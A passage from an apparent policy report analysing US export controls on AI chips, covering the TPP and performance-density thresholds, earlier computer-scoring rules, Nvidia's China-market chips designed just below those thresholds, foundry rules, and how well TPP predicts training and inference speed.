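But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one of them. Suppose that each step of a training run takes 1 second of arithmetic and 0.3 seconds of communication at 600 gigabytes a second. If the manufacturer cuts the bandwidth to 400, communication takes 0.45 seconds, and the step takes 1.45 seconds instead of 1.3. With a third less bandwidth, the chip is no longer controlled but keeps about 90 per cent of its training speed. In practice the loss of speed can be even smaller, because programmers can often have a chip keep calculating while it sends data.

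Nvidia sold versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its main rule of January 2025, which the February text corrected, that it had changed the parameters after learning that chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

The October 2023 rule removed the bandwidth condition and added density. Chips now have to stay below the TPP line and the density lines at once, so weakening one feature is no longer enough. BIS presented density as a guard against future workarounds, and the obvious one was to buy a large number of small chips. Had the agency kept only the 4,800 line, a designer could have cut an H100 into quarters:

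- Each quarter has 15,824 / 4 = 3,956 TPP, which is under 4,800.
- Each has an area of about 204 square millimetres, so the density is still 19.4.

Cutting a chip into four equal pieces changes neither the total arithmetic the pieces can do together nor the performance density of each piece, so the density threshold still covers all four. A chip with a density low enough to avoid the threshold needs more silicon, and usually more electricity, for the same amount of arithmetic, which makes a cluster of such chips more expensive to build and run.

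The density thresholds apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If an H100 were cut into ten pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,582 and fall outside 3A090 whatever its density. BIS presumably set this minimum because small, modern chips for phones and laptops also normally have high density. Splitting a chip this way is probably less useful than it looks, since ten pieces would need ten sets of memory and circuit boards and far more communication between packages.

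The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted a simpler rule. The 2022 version of entry 3A090 had four separate paragraphs for the processing score. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and others complained about the cost of compliance. BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand it, but worked on new parameters with its industry advisory committees and then rewrote the entry to simplify the calculations. The current version applies one formula to graphics processors, custom AI chips, reprogrammable chips and several other kinds.

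### Designed or marketed for data centres

Graphics cards for video games use much the same arithmetic as AI chips. The bandwidth condition had kept them out of the 2022 rule because they rarely have fast links to other chips. Without that condition, BIS needed another way to tell the two apart. Note 2 to 3A090 separates them by whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", and either design or marketing is enough.

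| | TPP under 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Designed or marketed for data centres | 3A090.a, 3A090.b or outside, depending on density | 3A090.a |
| Neither | Outside 3A090, whatever the density | 3A090.a, but eligible for a licence exception |

A chip with 4,000 TPP and an area of 400 square millimetres has a performance density of 10. If it is sold as a data-centre accelerator, it falls under 3A090.a. If it is designed and sold only for gaming, 3A090 does not apply. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it falls under 3A090.a even though it was not meant for data centres.

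The licence exceptions Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) let a company export some chips without applying for a licence. They cover data-centre chips in 3A090.b and other chips with 4,800 TPP or more. Under NAC, the exporter notifies BIS of a planned sale to China or another arms-embargoed country, and BIS can then require a full application. ACA covers other destinations on the American lists of countries of concern and requires no notice, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* explains. Neither exception covers data-centre chips in 3A090.a.

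Unlike TPP, this test is not numerical. An exporter using NAC must give BIS the chip's TPP and performance density, along with a datasheet or similar document showing what the chip is designed for and how it is marketed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). One notice can cover several shipments of the same item to the same user, up to the stated quantity and value. These documents describe the seller's intentions, but a buyer can still install gaming cards in a server room.

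### When the factory can't see the score

The calculation is easy for a company like Nvidia, which publishes its specifications. It is much harder for a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. The foundry has to decide whether it needs a licence to deliver an order, and its customer may lie about what the chip can do.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed several reasons foundries have difficulty judging a chip's performance. Contracts can forbid a foundry to study the customer's design file, and the file does not make performance obvious. A customer can also order a modest die and pay another company to package it into a chip that exceeds the thresholds. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could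 still reach the 3A090 thresholds.

BIS therefore told foundries and packaging companies to use things they can check. They must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nanometre generation or finer belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Under the 2025 text there were three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A chip designer that BIS has approved, or that meets its criteria for an "authorized" designer, attests to the TPP and the density.
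- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. To estimate the count, the foundry can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. A 280-square-millimetre die on a process that fits 100 million per square millimetre would count as having 28 billion transistors. Real designs are less tightly packed, so the estimate is usually too high. In close cases, the foundry may instead use standard software to count the transistors in the design file.

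The transistor count is a cruder measure than TPP. It includes the transistors in caches and control circuits, and it doesn't distinguish AI accelerators from other large processors. But the foundry can determine it without relying on the customer's report.

The November 2026 rule narrowed the other ways to overcome the presumption for some designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The 2025 text already reserved "authorized" status for designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly allied countries. According to Holland & Knight, designers elsewhere, notably in Israel, therefore face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. An April 2026 rule had given designers until the end of the year to apply for approval, according to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* (2026).

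### Composite theoretical performance and adjusted peak performance

American officials scored computers for export control long before AI accelerators existed. From the early 1990s until 2006, exporters rated a whole computer by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

Like TPP, CTP gave more weight to operations on longer numbers, but the weight rose less steeply with length. It was 1/3 + (bits / 96), which is 1 for a 64-bit operation, 0.67 for a 32-bit one and 0.5 for a 16-bit one. Under TPP, a 16-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 64-bit one. CTP also discounted extra processors. In a machine whose processors shared one memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent, so four processors of 1,000 MTOPS scored 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250. If the processors had separate memories, slow connections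 between them lowered the score further. An American measure therefore took account of links before the 2022 chip test did.

The limits did not keep up with ordinary computers. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the government raised the limit from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Buyers could also connect many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. In 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the system ineffective, citing clustering as one of its main reasons.

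In April 2006 the agency switched to adjusted peak performance (APP) through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), and deleted a section of special requirements for high-performance computers. The new formula was much shorter:

APP = Σ W × R

R is a processor's peak speed in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations a second. W is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised supercomputer chips that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors. Vector machines could sustain a large share of their peak speed on scientific problems, while ordinary processors spent much of their time waiting for memory. APP is measured in weighted teraflops. A computer with 1,000 ordinary processors, each capable of 0.1 trillion operations a second, has a peak of 100 trillion and an APP of 30. With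 vector processors of the same speed, its APP would be 90.

APP had the same problem with rising speeds. Its main limit for computers rose from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 12.5 in 2016. The increase to 12.5 followed a meeting of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* put the new limit into American law.

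APP is still in use for computers. In August 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, listed it among the requirements for computer licence applications. BIS needed a new measure, TPP, for AI chips because APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The A100 does 9.7 trillion such operations a second and 312 trillion at 16 bits, so APP leaves out almost all the performance that makes the chip useful for AI. Google's first tensor processing unit, an AI chip with 8-bit integer multipliers and a peak of 92 trillion operations a second, has a TPP of 736 and an APP of zero.

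## How chip makers designed products just below the thresholds

A chip maker can set a chip's total processing performance (TPP) almost exactly, because the score depends on how many arithmetic units the maker switches on and the speed it advertises. Since October 2022 Nvidia has used this freedom to build chips for China that fall just outside the American controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed the controls several times in response.

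### Why products gather below a line

Suppose a company earns $1 of profit per point of TPP on each chip it sells in China, and BIS approves one in ten applications for chips that score 4,800 or more. A chip with 10,000 TPP then earns $1,000 on average, while one with 4,799 TPP earns $4,799. A chip above the threshold earns more on average only if it scores above about 48,000, so the company would lower any design it had planned between 4,800 and 48,000 to just below 4,800.

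A price on each unit does not have this effect. If the same company had to buy permits at 10 cents per TPP under a cap, it would keep 90 cents of profit on each one, including both the 4,799th and the 4,801st. It might sell fewer chips or smaller ones, but it would have no reason to keep them just below a particular score.

Economists call a point where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in tax or other treatment a notch. The American Gas Guzzler Tax has several. A manufacturer owes nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon but $1,000 on one rated at 22.4, and the tax rises in further steps for less efficient cars. Fuel economy labels have milder notches because they show whole numbers, so 29.4 appears as 29 and 29.5 as 30. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers adjusted their ratings to just qualify for a lower tax or a higher number on the label.

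Like the chip rules, Japan's fuel economy rules use two measures, in this case fuel economy and weight. The required fuel economy falls in steps as a car gets heavier, so a carmaker can meet its target by making the car burn less fuel or by adding enough weight to reach an easier step. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for unusual clusters of cars at the weights where the target drops. They estimated that carmakers had added an average of 110 kilograms to 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles in response to the rules. The extra weight increases fuel use and makes the cars more dangerous to other people, which they estimated costs roughly $1 billion a year.

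Ito and Sallee call weight a "secondary attribute", a feature that affects compliance with a rule aimed at something else. In the chip rules, die area is a secondary attribute because a maker can lower a chip's performance density (PD) by using more silicon.

Governments usually make fuel economy rules depend on vehicle size to even out the cost of compliance. Density better fits another possible reason mentioned by Ito and Sallee, that an attribute may help predict harm the regulator cannot measure directly. Density helps show how cheaply a customer could combine many chips.

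Extra weight undermines the purpose of a fuel economy rule, but extra silicon makes computing more expensive for a restricted customer, which BIS presumably does not mind.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 had 4,992 TPP, which was above the 2022 rule's threshold for arithmetic. Its twelve links to other chips carried 50 gigabytes a second each, which put it exactly at the rule's threshold of 600 for such links. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with the same arithmetic speed but only eight working links. Those links carry 400 gigabytes a second and the connection to the rest of the server adds 64, so the total of 464 was below the threshold.

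The H800 followed in early 2023. It was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also reduced the 64-bit speed from 34 trillion operations a second to about 1 trillion, which matters to physicists but very little to AI developers. The 16-bit speed, which gives the H100 its TPP of about 15,800, stayed the same.

Biren, a Chinese chip designer, reportedly did something similar, lowering the published link speed of its BR100 from 640 gigabytes a second to below 600. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, made the chip, but the American rules cover many foreign-made chips because foundries use American tools and software.

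These chips fit the definition of gaming given at the start. The A800's counted data rate was 70 per cent of the A100's, but in the earlier worked example a cut of about this size slowed training by only roughly 10 per cent. The problem was mostly the rule's choice of measure, because training customers could give up link speed more easily than any other feature.

Sales continued for about a year. In August 2023 the press reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including roughly 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the link condition and added one on density. It gave most companies 30 days to adjust but told Nvidia within a week that the new requirements applied immediately to its data-centre chips. In the text of the rule, BIS had defended acting quickly on the grounds that a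 long delay after the 2022 controls would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

### The RTX 4090D

Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a total processing performance of about 5,285, too high for the October 2023 rule's exemption for chips not meant for data centres. Exporters could still send it to China under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, but they had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days while the agency decided whether to object.

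In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It has 14,592 of the basic processing units that Nvidia calls cores, where the RTX 4090 has 16,384, and both run at the same advertised speed:

- 5,285 × 14,592 / 16,384 = 4,707 TPP

The RTX 4090D's total processing performance is 2 per cent below the threshold. Its performance density is about 7.7, well above the strictest density threshold of 5.92, so the same chip marketed for data centres would have fallen under 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled category. The card has 11 per cent less processing performance than the RTX 4090 and the same memory bandwidth, but because of the threshold, that small reduction meant its sellers no longer had to notify anyone.

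Chinese workshops have also adapted gaming cards for servers by moving the processors of RTX 4090 cards onto new boards with twice the memory and adding coolers that fit server racks.

### The H20 and two smaller chips

Nvidia designed the H20, which went on sale in 2024, for data-centre customers. It uses the same die as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
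|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second, trillions | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Links to other chips, gigabytes a second | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 80 | 96 |

Links between chips no longer counted, so Nvidia restored them to full speed. Memory had never counted towards the score, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the original H100.

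To stay outside 3A090, the H20 had to score under 2,400 TPP and keep its density under 3.2. Its figures were 2,368 and 2.9.

Trade press reports from late 2023 gave specifications for two smaller data-centre chips, the L20 and the L2, which Nvidia planned to sell alongside it. The table shows the threshold each of these products avoided, with margins calculated from the specifications.

| Chip | Line it avoided | Chip's figure | Margin |
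|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 600 gigabytes a second between chips | 464 | 23% |
| H800 | 600 gigabytes a second between chips | 528 | 12% |
| RTX 4090D | 4,800 TPP | 4,707 | 2% |
| H20 | 2,400 TPP | 2,368 | 1% |
| H20 | density of 3.2 | 2.9 | 9% |
| L20 | density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 | 1,600 TPP | 1,544 | 3.5% |

The L2 has a density of about 5.25 and falls outside the rule only because the density thresholds do not apply below 1,600 TPP. Chip makers can design this close to the TPP limit because the score is calculated by multiplication, not measured in a laboratory test that might come out slightly high.

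Whether the H20's design counts as gaming the rule depends on the task. The chip has 15 per cent of the H100's TPP and runs at about 15 per cent of its speed on tasks limited by arithmetic, so TPP is a fair measure for those tasks. On tasks limited by memory bandwidth, such as generating the text of an answer, the H20 can be as fast as the H100 or faster, so the drop in TPP greatly overstates the loss in usefulness.

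### Which workarounds makers have used

The H20 shows that adding silicon is a practical way to lower performance density. With a TPP of 2,368, it needs a die of more than 740 square millimetres (2,368 / 3.2) to stay below the density line, and its die measures 814. At the H100's density, the same TPP would fit into 122 square millimetres. Nvidia did not need to add silicon, because the H100's die was already large enough and idle units count towards the area.

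Ito and Sallee's theory predicts the largest distortions where the secondary attribute is cheapest to change, and adding idle silicon to a chip costs little. If a finished wafer costs $16,000 and yields about 60 dies of this size, each die costs less than $300, while press reports put the price of an H20 at $12,000 or more.

A maker could go further with a chip made of four 800-square-millimetre dies and a total TPP of 4,700. Its performance density would be 1.47, so it would fall outside 3A090 despite having twice the TPP of an H20. No company appears to have built such a chip, and the large package would be expensive.

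Adding older, planar dies to a chip does not lower its performance density, because the rule does not count their area. Moving useful circuits onto such a die would raise the density, because it would reduce the counted area.

In theory, a maker could instead put all the arithmetic on planar dies. The chip would then have no applicable area, and presumably only the 4,800 TPP threshold would matter. Google's first tensor processing unit, made on a planar 28-nanometre process, delivered about 2.2 TPP per square millimetre. At that rate, a 4,799 TPP chip would need around 2,200 square millimetres of silicon, and it would use a lot of electricity.

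It is less clear whether low-precision formats allow more useful work at the same TPP. A chip that does 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP as one that does 592 trillion on 4-bit numbers. If developers learn to run a model with 4 bits instead of 8 and lose little quality, the second chip does twice as much useful work.

Nvidia's newer chips support 4-bit arithmetic, including the RTX 5090D, a gaming card launched in China in January 2025. The RTX 5090D scores about 4,750 under the TPP formula. Nvidia sells chips with the same format everywhere, so the format is hard to call a workaround, though it has the same effect on the measure as one. The definition does block one variant by counting the multiplication of a 4-bit parameter by a 16-bit number as a 16-bit operation.

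A designer might also replace multiplication with additions or table look-ups. The 2022 notes also covered "bit-manipulation" and "bitwise" operations, and one commenter complained that this could mean any kind of data processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced that loose count of operations with the present formula, which is based on multiply-accumulates. A chip that avoided multiply-accumulates might score very low, but nobody seems to sell one that could compete.

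Customers have linked many weak chips together. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic performance of one H100, and they draw about 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. The density threshold therefore made this approach less efficient but did not prevent it. Analysts estimated that Nvidia sold about a million H20s in 2024. Together these have roughly 2.4 billion TPP, as much as 150,000 H100s, and a per-chip threshold does not limit that total.

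### Controls on memory and on foundries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), with compliance due by the end of December 2024. BIS argued that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth, and that such models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyber operations.

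The control covers only memory that companies sell separately from a processor, so it did not affect the H20, whose main attraction was its large memory bandwidth. It instead hurt Chinese chip makers such as Huawei, which need to buy memory for their own processors. Analysts reported in 2025 that Chinese buyers had got around the control by obtaining HBM in packages with a very simple logic die, joined by solder weak enough for the buyer to separate the memory from the die.

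The January 2025 rule on foundries was aimed more at designers who misstated a chip's performance than at those who kept it below the threshold. In October 2024 a research firm had found a die made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had reportedly made the die for Sophgo, another Chinese designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the risk of designers misstating what a chip could do was "not hypothetical", and described repeated attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In January 2025 it also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, its register of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.

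BIS also described how chips could bunch just below its own warning threshold for foundries, 50 billion transistors. A customer could order a die with slightly fewer and have another company package it into a controlled product. The new rule replaced the warning with the presumption described in the previous section. A foundry can overcome that presumption by, for example, packaging the chip itself and attesting to a low transistor count.

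Designers can still aim just below the transistor limit. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. A die with the same TPP per transistor would score about 5,900 TPP at the new limit of 30 billion transistors, which is above the 4,800 threshold, and about 9,900 at the old warning line of 50 billion. The new limit reduced how much performance a dishonest customer could hide, but an honest foundry would still not see the true score.

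### The H20 licence requirement

BIS finally controlled the H20 without changing 3A090. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20, or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, to China and other arms-embargoed destinations. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia told investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments.

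The letter covered the two features that the 2023 formula had left out. It took effect about fifteen months after the H20 came to market. BIS sent it to a company instead of publishing a rule, so outsiders could learn its terms only from Nvidia and the press. The press reported that the new limit on memory bandwidth was about 1,400 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia then designed products to stay below that limit as well. It prepared the RTX 6000D, which used ordinary graphics memory and had a reported bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second. In August 2025 it also replaced the RTX 5090D with a version whose memory bandwidth was 1,344 gigabytes a second, down from 1,792.

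By then the government had reversed its position on the H20. In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August it agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 and the 2026 line

According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the January 2026 rule set limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and opened case-by-case review to the Nvidia H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,912, less than half a per cent below the TPP limit, and a memory bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second.

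AMD launched the MI325X in 2024, so it can't have designed the chip to fit a threshold set in 2026. BIS seems to have set that threshold just above chips it was willing to consider. In 2022 it did the reverse, placing its thresholds at or just below the A100's specifications. A chip's closeness to a threshold is therefore evidence of deliberate design only if the threshold came first, as it did for the A800, the RTX 4090D and the H20.

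The January rule's two thresholds don't account for density, so a maker could in principle take a newer, more efficient chip and cut it down to 20,900 TPP. The rule discourages this by tying the total TPP an exporter can ship to how much of the same product it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so the exporter would have to sell many of the reduced chips in the United States, where buyers can get the full version. The rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, so BIS no longer relies only on the seller's figures.

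The H20 falls outside 3A090, so the April 2025 letter governs it. In November 2026, the United States allowed sales of the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese-owned companies, with a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Nvidia had also asked to sell chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips.

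Nvidia has since stopped selling even the permitted chips. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200, to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had also left these chips out of its sales forecast. The company had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

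### The industry's case

Nvidia defended the A800 by saying, correctly, that it met the government's clear test for reduced export control and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. A company that sells a chip with 2,368 TPP obeys the rule, because BIS set the threshold at 2,400.

Companies also need a published numerical limit to plan around, because a chip takes years to develop. Unpublished limits can cause large losses. Nvidia built the H20 to fit the 2023 rule and sold it for more than a year, then took a multibillion-dollar charge after a government letter restricted its export.

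In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected a commenter's argument that companies' sophisticated compliance programmes should reduce the need for more controls. It replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", and so cannot replace rules that address the security concern. On this view, a maker who designs a chip just below a threshold does nothing wrong, and the agency has to keep moving the threshold. BIS promised regular reviews for this reason and accepted that it might have to revise its technical parameters over time.

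Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took a harder position in December 2023, warning chip makers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a threshold in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would put it under export controls the very next day. The H20 fitted that description fairly well, but her department did not act on it before she left office in January 2025.

Critics of these products need not claim that anyone broke a rule. The A800 was an A100 with a third of its links missing, which no customer wanted, so the only purpose of the change was to alter the chip's legal treatment. But legislators who want makers to sell weaker chips abroad can hardly object when they do. The objection has to be that the A800 and the H20 were stronger in practice than on the measures the rule used. The RTX 4090D is a weak example because its arithmetic performance fell about as much as its score did.

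Other commenters said that American companies reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, that broad controls lead foreign manufacturers to redesign their products without American parts, and that the 2022 rule had already significantly helped Chinese suppliers of materials. BIS answered that it was targeting key items that China did not make itself.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, lobbied for months on the grounds that keeping American chip makers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly adopted this argument in January 2026, when he defended the H200 policy as a way to strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

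The argument assumes that Chinese companies can buy the chips once Washington permits the sales. According to Financial Express, Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to encourage the use of domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter mainland China.

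## How closely processing performance tracks the harm

The harms that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names, such as better weapons and cyber-attacks, come from people who use AI models. Total processing performance (TPP) describes a chip, several steps earlier. The arithmetic that a developer can spend on a model is:

C = P × u × N × t

P is one chip's peak speed, u is the share of that speed the chip achieves on the job, N is the number of chips, and t is the time they run. The capability of the model this computation produces depends on the developer's methods, and what the model does depends on its users. TPP covers only P. It ranks chips well if u is similar for all of them, and it tracks harm well only if the later steps don't vary much either.

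### Achieved speed in training

A chip's peak arithmetic speed predicts its training speed fairly well. During training, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it reads a block of parameters from memory once and uses it thousands of times. As a result, the multipliers usually limit its speed.

In 2024 Meta reported that its H100s reached 43 per cent of their 16-bit peak when about 8,000 of them trained the largest Llama 3 model, and 41 per cent when it used about 16,000. Huawei reported 30 per cent in 2025 for a large model on about 6,000 of its own Ascend processors. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its published figures allow an estimate:

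- 37 billion parameters in use for each token × 14.8 trillion tokens × 6 = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- 2.66 million chip-hours at the 16-bit peak = 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations
- 3.3 / 9.5 = 35 per cent

DeepSeek did much of this work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the H800's peak is twice as high, so the true share is between 17 and 35 per cent. Even if it is 17 per cent, u varies by a factor of only about two and a half across these companies, while the TPP of the data-centre chips in the previous section varies by a factor of ten.

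These figures come from training runs that succeeded. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training. A chip with immature software can have a high TPP and still be of little use to a developer.

### Achieved speed in generating text

A chip runs a finished model in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt, which engineers call prefill, and then generates the answer one token at a time, which they call decode. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula for the speed limit:

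achieved speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it reads. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a program must perform about 295 operations per byte to keep the chip's multipliers busy.

Prefill easily exceeds that number, because all the tokens in the prompt share each read of the parameters. In decode, a chip serving one request reads each two-byte parameter for only one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, which uses about 0.3 per cent of the H100's peak performance.

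Companies raise the figure by serving many requests together, so that the requests share each read of the model's weights. But the chip also has to reread the key-value cache, which holds data on each request's earlier tokens, and requests cannot share that. For Alibaba's Qwen3, decode needs roughly 100 times as much memory traffic per operation as prefill, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, ran four models on an H100 and measured how much of the chip's sustained throughput the main matrix calculations used. The share was 73 to 97 per cent during prefill, and 6.5 to 12.7 per cent during decode with one to eight requests at a time. With 32 requests, the measured share for one model rose to about 72 per cent, but the chip processes rows in fixed blocks of 64, so half of each block held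 no real data. Commercial services often batch more requests than this, so they probably use the chip more fully. Even so, *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) disputes the common assumption that arithmetic becomes the limit on decode once the batch is large.

Which stage matters more depends on the work. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that decode takes most of the time for short prompts, but prefill takes longer beyond a certain length. AI agents complicate this because they send long prompts, most of which the system has already processed. Engineers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, write in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) that most requests now only add to a stored prompt. When Siavashi and colleagues stored nearly all of a 2,048-token prompt, the matrix calculations fell to 8 to 11 per cent of the chip's throughput, about the same as in decode.

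Memory bandwidth would also be an imperfect measure. In the tests reported in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), when serving one request at a time, the H100 used a smaller share of its peak bandwidth than the less powerful chips. An L4, a much cheaper Nvidia chip, did the same job at a substantially lower cost per token.

### The H20 against the H100

Published estimates of the H20's performance contradict one another. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that one of these chips, not yet in mass production, would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also gives the H20 a 20 per cent lead over the H100. Tom's Hardware reported that the H20 was 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI work, and the Institute for Security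 and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it an estimated six times less powerful than the H200.

Most of these figures can be reproduced from the datasheets:

- The H20's memory bandwidth divided by the H100's is 4,000 / 3,350 = 1.19.
- The H100's 16-bit peak divided by the H20's is 989 / 148 = 6.7.
- The H100's 16-bit peak divided by the H20's 8-bit peak is 989 / 296 = 3.3, which mixes two formats.

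So each side may have quoted the ratio that suited the task it had in mind. Neither ratio holds for text generation in general, because the result also depends on how the model is built.

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), from the Chinese developer StepFun, shows how much this matters. It gives the theoretical cost of generating text on several chips and each chip's rental price. Dividing the price by the cost gives the number of tokens each chip would produce in an hour. The table compares the H20 with the H800, which has the same peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth as the H100. A model's "intensity" is the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads from the key-value cache, and the context is the amount of text it is working with.

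| Model | Intensity | H20 speed as a share of H800 speed, 8,000-token context | Same, 32,000-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 512 | 17% | 17% |
| Step-3 | 128 | 32% | 50% |
| Qwen3 MoE | 32 | 76% | 104% |

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H800's TPP. That is about right as a measure of their relative performance on DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache heavily and does a lot of arithmetic to use it. For Qwen3 with a long context, TPP understates the H20's relative performance by a factor of seven. These figures assume that each chip always runs at its limit, and real systems fall short of that by different amounts.

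Moonshot's engineers come closer to a real test by timing a trillion-parameter model on groups of eight chips and using the results to calculate the whole system's throughput. By their estimate, four groups of H200s could process prompts for 2.45 requests a second, and nine groups of H20s could do so for 2.11, on the same mix of requests. Each H200 was therefore about 2.6 times as fast as an H20 at prefill, the stage where arithmetic should matter most, although its TPP is 6.7 times as high. The researchers attribute the smaller gap in speed to memory and communication, which they say tend to limit short prompts more than arithmetic does.

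TPP does not reflect the H200's advantage over the H100 at inference, which means running a trained model. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* gives both chips the same TPP, since they use the same logic die. The H200 is better at inference because it has more and faster memory, and Nvidia has advertised a gain of up to 90 per cent on one model.

TPP tracks speed more closely across different makes of chip when the model is heavy on arithmetic. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares chips running DeepSeek-R1. Huawei's Ascend 910 has about 76 per cent of the H100's TPP, and it processed prompts at 90 per cent of the H100's speed and generated text at 89 per cent. The Ascend figures come from Huawei's own system, and the generation tests used different numbers of simultaneous requests. The paper also lists two prompt-processing speeds for the H800,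 4,026 tokens a second in DeepSeek's live service and 7,839 in a test run, so the way a company ran the chip made more difference than the choice between these chips.

The gap between TPP and usefulness matters more as inference grows. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) expects inference to account for up to two-thirds of all AI computing this year. Developers also use inference to improve models, by generating training data and by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* objected that the controls concentrated on training hardware and overlooked this.

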